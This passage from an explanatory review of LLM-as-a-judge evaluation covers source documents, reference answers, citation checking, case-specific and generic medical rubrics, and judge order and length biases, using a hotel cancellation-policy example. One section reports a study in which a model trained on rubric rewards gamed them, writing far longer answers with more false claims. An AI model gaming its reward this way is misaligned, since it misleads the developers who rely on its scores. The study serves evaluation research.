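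More detail can also cause more false alarms. In the dataset of checkable instructions, a list of 25 requirement types raised the share of errors found by 7.7 points but the false-alarm rate by 19. The hotel could start with one sentence: "Report a rule, fee or deadline only if the policy doesn't contain it." The judge would then not flag a friendly greeting just because it isn't in the policy.

Criteria that state the facts, such as "Gives any deadline other than the 48-hour one", can replace some of the source policy. But if the chatbot invents a free shuttle bus and no criterion mentions transport, the judge still needs the policy to recognise the invention.

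### When a reference answer helps

Many developers already have a reference answer for each test question, and it is shorter than the source. Whether it can replace the source depends on how many good answers the question has. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 310 news summaries in which people had marked each sentence as correct or not:

| Given to the judge with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
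|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| A reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference summary did not help the judge on its own, and showing it alongside the article removed most of the article's benefit. This is probably because two good summaries of an article can include different facts. If a true sentence is missing from the reference, the judge may treat it as unsupported even when the article supports it. Two repeats gave nearly the same results, but all runs used the same judge and the same set of summaries.

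On questions with one correct answer, showing the judge the reference answer helped more than showing it the source. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. This fits what Chandak and colleagues found when they gave judges the answers to maths problems. The comparison slightly favours the reference, because a correct candidate answer repeats it.

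References for factual questions can be incomplete too. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with references made 66 false fails and only 5 false passes, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. On 26 correct answers that the references had missed, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch needs another check.

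A judge may follow a reference even when it is wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave judges a deliberately false solution for marking students' work. The judges' marks were less accurate than with no solution at all, and some correct answers received almost no marks. The judges still ranked the students fairly well, though Gemini's rank correlation fell from 0.845 to 0.744.

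Judges can also disregard a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges tended to follow their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference, even though they were instructed to use the reference. A developer can't rely on a judge either to follow a reference or to notice when it is wrong, so someone has to check the references first.

A judge can write its own reference answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) has the judge answer the question before it grades the candidate. This helped the judge catch wrong answers when its own was right, but made its grading worse when its own was wrong.

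The same thing may happen without an instruction. On one set of factual questions, Kumar and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest that the question led the judge to recall its own answer and compare the candidate answer with it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

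### Judging citations from memory

Citations are a good test of a model's memory, because its training data may have included the real ones. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, gave 13 models 100 bibliographic entries, one at a time, and asked whether each matched a real publication. Half the entries were valid, and the invalid ones came from papers published at leading AI and computer security conferences.

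On average, the models judged 38% of the entries correctly, including 30% of the valid ones and 46% of the invalid ones. Only ERNIE, a Baidu model, did better than chance, at 56%. It would have scored perfectly on a test with only invalid entries, since it caught all 50, but it also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones (88%).

The average is strangely low, since random guessing should score about 50%. The choice of entries may partly explain this. Authors and reviewers had already missed the invalid citations, and some may have been real papers with the wrong title, which Xu and colleagues also classed as invalid. The result is good evidence that these models, all from 2025 or earlier, could not check such entries reliably, but it is less useful for estimating how often they would be wrong about ordinary citations.

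Xu and colleagues enabled online search for the models through OpenRouter, a service that connects to many companies' models, but they warn that the setting may not activate the companies' own search tools. The setting made little difference in a separate experiment where the models wrote citations, of which 52.7% were invalid with it off and 54.8% with it on. The judging test therefore shows very little about how a judge with a working search tool would perform.

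Xu and colleagues' own checker searches for a citation's title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and it accepts the citation if it finds a title at least 90% similar. When they checked samples of its verdicts on model-written citations by hand, it was right about all 400 acceptances and 392 of the 400 rejections.

The same program did much worse on published papers, where invalid citations are rare. It flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million citations, but 16 people spent a month checking the flagged citations and found that only 739, or 29%, were invalid. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of citation checkers, the ICLR conference also reported a significant rate of false positives from its automatic reference checker in 2026.

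### Judging citations with tools

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested models that could search and read. They put errors into excerpts from American legal briefs and added summaries of cases written by models, many of them wrong. With tools, a model could look up a case in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, read the opinion and search the web. The table covers the 390 test excerpts:

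| Model | Errors found, no tools | Errors found, with tools | Correct flags, no tools | Correct flags, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | 62.8% | not tested | 76.1% |

"Correct flags" is the share of a model's flags that pointed to a real error. Every model tested both with and without tools found more errors with them, but a larger share of Gemini's and Qwen's flags were then false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found fewer errors than GPT-5 with tools, but about three quarters of its flags were correct.

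GPT-5 caught 56% of the invalid entries in Xu and colleagues' citation test, where search was turned on but may not have worked, and, without tools, 58% of the errors in the legal citation test. The tasks were too different to compare these results directly, but the gain from tools in the legal test suggests that the 38% average is not a limit on what judges can do.

With tools, GPT-5 found all of the non-existent cases and mismatched case names, 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented rulings. It found only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. The perfect score on non-existent cases probably overstates its ability, because the test citations named series of law reports that don't exist, while a chatbot's fabrication is more likely to name a real series.

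Looking things up also takes time. GPT-5 used an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and in three of the categories, more than a third of the errors it missed were ones it had not checked when it reached the 30-step limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes reducing the number of searches by having the judge answer from memory when it is confident, search the web when it isn't, and abstain if it is still unsure. This requires the judge to detect its own uncertainty, which the small models that Yu and colleagues tested often failed to do.

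### When the record has gaps

A lookup can mislead the judge if the database is incomplete. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code flagged 11%. The better checkers searched other sources, such as other court documents that cited the same case.

In that test, gaps in the database led to false fails. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* that such gaps can also lead to false passes. They asked judges whether an answer cited an outdated document, using internet technical standards, whose publisher records exactly which document replaced which. The judge saw the question, the answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that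 stated the replacement, so the judge had to infer it.

When the judges also had a correct record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple program that looked up the record would have caught all 48. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". They also tested 48 answers citing older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced, where an objection would be a false alarm:

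| Judge | Outdated citations caught, out of 24: texts only | With incomplete record | With record and warning | False alarms, out of 48: texts only | With incomplete record | With record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

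Every judge caught fewer outdated citations with the incomplete record than with the texts alone, and in most of the missed cases it raised no objection of any kind. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not reverse the drop. A second random set of deletions produced the same drop in all four judges.

A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but also brought back most or all of their false alarms. Labelling the record an unverified note had a similar effect on these three. They seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record case by case. Gemma recovered only a few of its catches.

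A judge can reasonably trust an official-looking record when nothing suggests that it has gaps. It is more worrying that the judges rarely mentioned the conflict. When Shah and colleagues added a way to report a conflict, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, and no other judge used it for more than three. The test covers one collection of documents and only 36 different deleted replacements, so the differences between judges are uncertain.

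The hotel can run a small version of this test on its own judge. If the hotel introduced a waiver for illness last week and nobody has updated the judge's copy of the policy, the judge will probably fail a chatbot that correctly mentions the waiver. If the hotel has abolished a waiver that the judge's copy still lists, the judge will probably pass an answer that promises it. The hotel could put both errors into a test copy of the policy, add a dated notice from the manager that contradicts that copy, and count how often the judge reports the conflict.

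## Case-specific criteria compared with generic helpfulness rubrics

After giving its judge the policy, the hotel must decide whether the judge should use criteria written for each question or one generic rubric for helpfulness, clarity and accuracy. Experiments on medical answers show that a specific criterion works well when it mentions the fact the answer got wrong. In the largest experiment, though, about two thirds of the errors concerned something that no question-specific criterion mentioned.

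### What each kind of rubric leaves to the judge

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between specific and generic criteria with the question of what causes type 1 diabetes. A specific criterion could be whether the answer identifies an autoimmune attack on the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas, and a generic one could be whether the answer is factually correct. The judge has to know the cause to apply the generic criterion, but can apply the specific one just by reading the answer, because whoever wrote it already knew the cause.

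The generic criterion has the advantage of covering every false statement an answer could contain, including those that the writer of a list of specific criteria didn't think of. It can also be reused for the next question without being rewritten.

A judge with a generic rubric and no copy of the hotel's policy would probably rate answer A highest, since it solves the guest's problem by promising a waiver. It would also have no reason to rank answer C, which invents a five-day deadline, below answer B, which is accurate. Under the hotel's own criteria, B scores well above both, but only because the negative criterion covers inventions of any kind.

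*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a study of reusable rubrics, gives a similar example. A shop gives customers 30 days to return electronics, but a well-written chatbot answer says 60. A judge that looks for answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" may still rate it highly. This is only an illustration, but Farrow and colleagues have measured how often similar cases occur in medicine.

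### The MedHallu experiment

MedHallu is a set of medical questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible false one that a language model wrote. The questions come from the titles of research papers, and the correct answers from the conclusions of their abstracts. Farrow and colleagues used 490 of 1,000 questions and left out the rest because their correct answers referred to "our findings" or similar, which gave those answers an unfair advantage. Each false answer has a difficulty rating based on how many of three strong models failed to spot it, and 195 of the 490 were rated hard.

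The researchers compared three kinds of rubric:

- **Generic:** 12 handwritten criteria for every question, three of which ask about factual accuracy.
- **OpenRubrics:** about 8 criteria per question from a small model, whose instructions asked for universal principles instead of topic-specific points.
- **RubricHub:** about 29 criteria per question from several models, most of them naming a particular fact. These models could read the rest of the paper's abstract.

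Three judges scored every answer separately. The measure was paired AUROC, the share of pairs in which the sound answer scores higher, with ties counting half:

paired AUROC = (pairs in which the sound answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that the sound answer always scores higher, and 0.5 is chance. A judge that ties every pair gets 0.5, and so does one that scores the false answer higher half the time, so the share of ties is needed to tell them apart.

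| Judge | Generic: all | Generic: hard | OpenRubrics: all | OpenRubrics: hard | RubricHub: all | RubricHub: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.397 | 0.626 | 0.513 | 0.785 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.649 | 0.500 | 0.658 | 0.582 | 0.817 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.641 | 0.669 | 0.580 | 0.826 | 0.792 |

The very specific criteria helped the weaker judges most. With the generic rubric, Qwen3-14B did worse than chance on the hard questions, preferring the false answer in 46.7% of pairs and the correct one in 26.2%. False answers to the hard questions tended to score well on qualities such as relevance and completeness. Farrow and colleagues attribute this to the answers being confidently wrong.

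More specific rubrics did not consistently distinguish better for GPT-4.1, so the paper's summary that they do is too simple. Over all questions, RubricHub's lead over the generic rubric was small enough to be chance, and the generic rubric scored slightly higher on the easy and medium questions. OpenRubrics did clearly worse than the generic rubric, perhaps because its criteria were not specific and addressed accuracy less directly. A judge with a good deal of knowledge of published medicine can evidently do well when asked only whether an answer is accurate, but that knowledge would not help it judge answers about the hotel's cancellation rules.

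To find out which criteria accounted for the difference, Farrow and colleagues had a model sort the 5,633 RubricHub criteria for the hard questions. About 79% were fact checks that a reference book could settle, and the rest concerned things like tone or structure. Without the fact checks, the share of pairs in which GPT-4.1 scored the correct answer higher fell from 77.4% to 46.7%, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Its paired AUROC on these questions fell from 0.792 to 0.662.

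Part of this drop probably comes from having far fewer criteria, since a shorter list gives two answers fewer chances to differ. Removing the same number of randomly chosen criteria would have been a useful comparison. A more convincing result is that, among criteria that at least one of the two answers met, the fact checks distinguished the two answers about twice as often as the other criteria did.

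MedHallu is also an unusually easy test for specific criteria, because the RubricHub models wrote the criteria from the abstract whose conclusion is the correct answer. A simple model that only measured whether the abstract supported each answer did nearly as well on the hard questions. The specific criteria therefore seem to have worked largely by giving the judge information from the abstract.

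### Planted errors in three medical benchmarks

Few real rubrics have such a convenient source, so Farrow and colleagues also tested three existing benchmarks. These were HealthBench, with its physician-written criteria, HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own questions, and LiveMedBench, which uses cases from the internet. The procedure was:

1. OpenAI's o3 answers a question from the benchmark.
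2. Two models separately decide which of 13 types of error someone could plant in that answer, and both must agree.
3. Another model plants one error with a small edit, without reference to the rubric.
4. A program checks the size of the edit. A further model checks that the error is present, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and reads naturally. A failed edit gets one more attempt.
5. The benchmark's usual judge scores the original and altered answers separately, one criterion at a time.

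One edit replaced the paracetamol or ibuprofen suggested for a child's ear infection with aspirin, which can give children a dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, read 117 HealthBench pairs to check whether such edits mattered, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. They were unanimous about wrong doses, wrong thresholds and advice to wait when a patient needed care.

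The reviewers disagreed about how much invented evidence matters. One altered answer cited a made-up analysis of over 15,000 cases to support a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought the fabrication would not change the patient's treatment, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to agree to the treatment.

The scores often failed to change:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
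|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench, so an error is less likely to change the score. Some of the wins and losses are noise. When Farrow and colleagues repeated the HealthBench grading, 13% of the pairs moved between win, tie and loss, although the overall figures hardly changed.

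A better judge model helps somewhat. On a similar set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 0.608 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.656. On the 41 pairs with an unsupported extra diagnosis, GPT-4.1 scored 0.512 and Gemini 0.780, so the weakness on these pairs seems to have come from GPT-4.1 rather than the rubric. Both judges scored near chance on pairs with wrong thresholds.

The percentages show that an answer can score well on HealthBench and still contain a dangerous mistake. They don't measure how often a rubric would miss a chatbot's natural errors, because the errors tested were small and artificial, and nobody checked the original answers for other mistakes.

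### Why wrong doses, wrong thresholds and added claims slip through

The results varied greatly by type of error. The next table gives HealthBench's paired AUROC for six types, and the share of altered answers for which no question-specific criterion concerned the altered content. A majority vote of three models determined whether a criterion concerned that content.

| Planted error | Paired AUROC | No relevant specific criterion |
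|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 0.774 | 45% |
| Wrong dose | 0.541 | 72% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 0.524 | 80% |
| Wrong threshold | 0.518 | 88% |
| Fabricated evidence | 0.516 | 95% |

A physician writing criteria for a question about chest pain will probably include one about emergency care, so an answer that tells the patient to wait loses points. The physician can catch a wrong blood-pressure target only by foreseeing that the answer will mention a target and writing down the right number. Additions are even harder to foresee, because an answer could add any study or diagnosis. An invented study can also be added without removing any correct content, so the answer still meets every positive criterion it met before.

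A question-specific criterion is better than a generic one at catching an error only if it concerns that error. Farrow and colleagues report a paired AUROC, here calculated for single criteria instead of total scores, of 0.61 for specific criteria that concerned the altered content and 0.54 for generic ones. The generic ones are the consensus criteria that HealthBench shares between questions. Only 8% of the specific criteria concerned the altered content, and the other 92% scored 0.508, no better than chance. Pooling all the specific criteria gives roughly 0.52, slightly below the generic ones.

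When a question had a relevant specific criterion, that criterion helped the judge catch wrong numbers, which it caught no better than chance with generic criteria. Relevant specific criteria scored 0.616 on wrong doses and 0.638 on wrong thresholds, compared with 0.511 and 0.501 for generic ones. But generic criteria did about as well on wrong treatments (0.667 against 0.677) and on needless advice to seek urgent care (0.651 against 0.604, a difference that could be due to chance). The judge seems to have enough medical knowledge to detect an unsuitable treatment, but it misses a slightly wrong number unless a criterion states the right one.

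Farrow and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between coverage and specificity, and longer rubrics do not remove it. HealthBench questions with 16 or more criteria had fewer ties than those with six or fewer, but the extra criteria often broke ties in favour of the altered answer. When a pair did not tie, the original answer won 67.8% of the time with the long rubrics and 87.8% with the short ones. The paired AUROC was about the same, at 0.597 for the long rubrics and 0.573 for the short ones.

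Judges apply question-specific criteria more consistently than generic ones. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 87.6% of the question-specific criteria (kappa 0.75), but on only 70.7% of the generic ones (kappa 0.31).

### A standing criterion for fabricated evidence

One remedy is to list kinds of error instead of individual errors. Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 error types into 13 criteria that apply to any question, each worth −7 points. The criterion for fabricated evidence asks whether the answer cites a fictional study, statistic or guideline. GPT-4.1 then judged the HealthBench answers with and without planted errors:

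| Planted error | Criterion triggered by altered answers | Criterion triggered by their originals |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 90.6% | 1.1% |
| Needless advice to seek urgent care | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong treatment | 61.8% | 0.0% |
| Wrong dose | 30.8% | 1.4% |
| Wrong threshold | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| Omission | 2.2% | 0.0% |

A further test showed that the result for fabricated evidence is not a solution, because GPT-4.1 also flagged answers that cited real studies. The researchers took 30 of the altered answers and replaced the invented studies with real ones published after 2024. GPT-4.1 still flagged 29 of them, in one case on the grounds that "2026 is in the future". It also flagged 8 of 10 answers that cited real studies from before 2024, so its knowledge cutoff was not the only problem.

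On answers that cite a study, the criterion flagged 90.6% of the fake studies and 37 of the 40 real ones, a balanced accuracy of about 0.49. The low rate on the original answers probably means few of them cited a specific study. GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted mostly to whether an answer cited a study, much as ERNIE rejected most of the valid references in Xu and colleagues' test. A chatbot trained on this criterion would probably learn to stop citing studies.

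The other criteria also had drawbacks. About 45% of the original answers triggered the criterion for failing to ask for more information. More than 70% of the answers with a wrong treatment also triggered a criterion for another type of error, so an answer could lose 14 points or more for one mistake.

### Searching for every claim

The other remedy is to give the judge evidence. Farrow and colleagues used a simplified version of SAFE, a fact-checking method from Google DeepMind. GPT-4.1 splits an answer into separate claims, searches Google for each one, and decides whether the results support it. They tested it on 380 HealthBench pairs where the rubric had given both answers the same score, so anything it found was something the rubric had missed.

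The planted error appeared in the list of claims 88.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported, so the method caught about 78% of the errors. It caught all 35 cases of fabricated evidence and about 83% of the wrong doses, but only about 61% of the wrong thresholds.

The method also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. No one checked whether those claims were true, so some of the flags may have been correct. The paper is unclear about what the figure counts. In the main text, it is the share of original answers with at least one flagged claim, but in a note to the detailed results, it is the share of altered claims that were flagged in their original wording. The second would be far worse, because under the first most claims could still have passed. Answers contained about 32 claims on average, and one flag was enough for an answer to count.

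Checking 32 claims takes 32 searches and many more calls to the judge than grading with a rubric. The researchers wanted to try MedScore, a medical fact-checking method that uses a better source, but it split each answer into about 170 claims, so running it would have exceeded their budget.

If a web search finds no support for a medical claim, the claim may be false or the search may have been poor. If the hotel's complete policy contains no five-day refund deadline, a chatbot has no basis for promising one. Claim-by-claim checking should therefore work better against a short, complete document than against the internet, though Farrow and colleagues did not test this.

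### Coarse and specific rubrics in other studies

Other research also supports using specific criteria, but mostly on easier tests. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared four ways of judging HealthBench answers: no rubric, 5 broad qualities such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared between questions, and the physicians' question-specific criteria. Several Qwen models, acting as judges, had to score a good answer above a bad one. They did best with the question-specific criteria, while the coarser criteria often produced ties because both answers met them.

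In that test, physicians wrote the good answers, and a model wrote the bad ones to satisfy criteria for unrelated questions, so many of the bad ones were probably off topic. Picking the better of two such answers is much easier than noticing one wrong dose in an otherwise identical text. The result shows that specific criteria help a judge recognise a relevant answer, but it is little evidence on whether they help a judge detect fabrications.

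Dhole also had a model write the criteria. When given only the question, the model wrote criteria that didn't match the physicians' well. It wrote better ones when it was also shown the physicians' criteria for similar questions. A hotel with good criteria for 50 common questions could use them the same way to draft criteria for the next 50.

RubricsTree, a system from Zhang, Li and colleagues at Google Research (2026), is a compromise between case-specific and generic rubrics. It has more than 100 narrow yes-or-no criteria for chatbots that use a person's health data, such as sleep or heart-rate readings. Experts developed these while reviewing 4,000 real questions, and a model selects the relevant criteria for each new question. RubricsTree's verdicts agreed with those of six other experts at a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for a judge that scored answers on broad principles.

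The team also had chatbots answer from false data, such as a made-up blood-pressure reading. RubricsTree scored these answers below the ones based on correct data 97% to 100% of the time. The principle-based judge did so 49% to 58% of the time, which is close to guessing. In nine of the 16 combinations of question type and damaged input, the principle-based judge gave the degraded answers a higher average score than the correct ones.

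RubricsTree includes criteria on whether an answer fits the user's own data, which cover this kind of error. The comparison therefore can't show how much of its lead comes from those criteria and how much from using narrow criteria in general. Only one of the six experts was an experienced physician. The selection step can also leave out a rare but important criterion.

Evidence from outside medicine is thinner. Pathak and colleagues found that problem-specific rubrics clearly improved the marking of algorithm problems but made no difference on a Java exam. Roy and colleagues tested only reusable rubrics, which six methods derived from human preferences or task descriptions. No method was best on every measure, and rubrics that produced good agreement between judges could still be easy to exploit.

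To measure this, the researchers had a model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model, which did not see the score, checked whether each answer was a violation. With the original criteria, 46.4% of the attempts earned a high score and were confirmed as violations. They then rewrote the generic criteria, for example by stating what not to reward or by capping the score when something essential was missing. This reduced the rate to 36.0%, with almost no change in agreement between judges.

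None of these studies compared case-specific and generic rubrics on customer-service answers with planted fabrications. The medical results are the closest available evidence for the hotel.

### When developers train on rubric scores

When developers use rubric scores as rewards, the chatbot can exploit gaps in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, using RubricHub's criteria. The judge that supplied the rewards agreed with the majority of three frontier models on about 92% of verdicts, so its mistakes were not the main problem.

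The three frontier models then compared answers from before and after training. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
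| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% was on criteria about errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher, so they seem to have had more errors simply because they were longer.

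The judges without the case-specific rubrics were in effect using a generic one, since they rated five named qualities and gave an overall score. Their ratings showed a decline that the case-specific criteria did not. But their instructions were also to put an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is reasonable, but it may have favoured the original model's shorter answers.

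Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubrics' balance and the loss of accuracy only as a correlation. They did not run the obvious test, which would be to train another model on rubrics with more penalties for errors. On science questions, the overall rating fell by much less, about 0.3 points.

On HealthBench questions, the trained model's factual correctness fell by 0.42 points instead of 0.85. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content, which the researchers consider consistent with the milder results. But this weighting can't explain the smaller drop, because the model was not trained on those rubrics and the judges who rated its factual correctness did not use them.

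### Combining criteria, a fabrication check and the policy

The hotel can use both kinds of rubric. Specific criteria suit facts it can foresee, such as the fee and the 48-hour limit. Thresholds are also less of a problem for a hotel than for a physician, because a medical answer may contain dozens of numbers while a cancellation policy has only a few. A criterion such as "Gives any deadline other than the 48-hour one" covers every wrong deadline at once.

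For everything else, the hotel can add the same check to every question: "States a rule, fee, deadline or service that the policy does not contain." This check is as broad as a generic criterion, but the judge needs to see the policy to apply it. Otherwise the judge would have to guess whether a rule is invented from how it sounds, as GPT-4.1 did with the real studies.

The judge could do this check claim by claim, listing each rule, fee, deadline or service in the answer and quoting the policy sentence that supports it, or writing "none" if no sentence does. A hotel answer a few sentences long might contain three or four such claims, so checking it would take far less work than checking a medical answer with 32.

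The standing check's result should stay separate from the rubric score. Answer C would then get 8/8 for its correct content and a flag for one unsupported claim, and the flag alone would fail it. This avoids penalising the five-day deadline under two criteria. It also prevents a chatbot from compensating for an invented rule by including more correct facts, which the trained model in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment could do.

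A generic rubric is still useful for judging clarity, tone and relevance. If a new version of the chatbot scores higher on the specific criteria but lower on the generic rubric, staff should read some of its answers to see whether they have become longer without becoming better.

None of these studies tested the whole combination. Even when they had the source document, the judges in Kumar and colleagues' clearest experiment misjudged roughly a fifth of the claims, so staff should also read a sample of the answers that pass.

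## Order, length and repeatability, and how to test a judge

Even with good criteria and the full policy, a judge's verdict can depend on irrelevant details, such as which answer comes first or what an earlier judge decided. Norman and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of such effects, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. All the judges compared pairs of answers using the same prompt, with any built-in reasoning switched off.

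On MT-Bench, each judge's plain agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 85% agreement but a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap. The rest seems to come from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out and the kappa apparently includes.

The choice of test also affects which judge looks best. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct. A developer who needs a judge to catch false statements should give more weight to tests like JudgeBench.

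### Order of the answers

To test for order effects, a developer shows the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. Norman and colleagues measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. It was 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a developer can't assume that models from the same family behave alike.

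This measure can miss order effects that cancel out. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. In 10 pairs it always picks whichever answer comes first, and in another 10 it always picks whichever comes second. Its measured order bias is zero, but its choice depends on the order in a fifth of the pairs. A developer should also count how many verdicts change after the swap. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, did this for eight judges on a deliberately difficult set of pairs. The rate ranged from 32% for the smallest model down to between 12% and 15% for four releases of the Chinese model MiniMax.

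Repeating a test in the same order doesn't reveal the problem, as three of Norman and colleagues' judges show:

| Judge | Agreement with itself on repeated runs | Order bias | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |

The most repeatable of the three is also the most biased and the least accurate. Repeatability doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

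The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if it wins both times, which doubles the number of judge calls. The hotel can avoid the problem by grading one answer at a time, but the order of other parts of the prompt can still affect the grade.

### Length

Norman and colleagues found almost no sign that their 21 judges preferred long answers, although early judges had a reputation for doing so. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They contrast this with studies from 2023, which they say found that length and style explained 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts.

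The two figures are not directly comparable. A correlation of 0.011 corresponds to about 0.01% of the variance, so if both studies measured the same thing, the effect would have shrunk more than a thousandfold. The near-zero correlation is also odd, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their one prompt and one measure of length.

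Padding an answer is a more direct test, because it adds length without adding content. Yang and colleagues found that a fixed, harmless piece of padding affected 55% of the smallest model's verdicts and roughly 13% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Yet MiniMax M2.7 had the smallest length correlation of any judge in Norman and colleagues' study, at 0.0004. The two studies used different questions, but together they suggest that padding can affect a judge's verdicts even when the judge shows no general preference for long answers.

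Elaborate writing can also mislead a judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, the classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, on pairs of answers in which only one was right. Jev's accuracy fell from 85.4% when both answers had the same style to 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%.

Length can also change a ranking of chatbots. In Ayyagari's study, three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. When the comparison used only answers close in length to a common baseline, two of the three judges preferred Claude Opus 4.5. Length did not explain every surprising result, since a smaller Qwen model that wrote longer answers than Qwen3-235B still ranked above it after two corrections for length.

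### Preference for the judge's own writing

A judge might favour its own answers or those of a related model, as Liu and colleagues' GPT-4 judge seemed to do with GPT-3.5's summaries. More recent evidence is limited.

Ayyagari found one possible case of a judge favoring its own answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge that ranked its own answers above those of Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. But a length limit cut off some answers, and the judges may have treated unfinished answers differently.

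A judge may score a related model highly because that model is better, so a fair test for favouritism compares the judge with an unrelated one. Suppose a Qwen judge gives a Qwen chatbot 4.2 and a rival 3.9, while an unrelated judge gives them 4.1 and 3.9. The Qwen judge's gap is 0.3 and the unrelated judge's is 0.2, so only the extra 0.1 might be favouritism.

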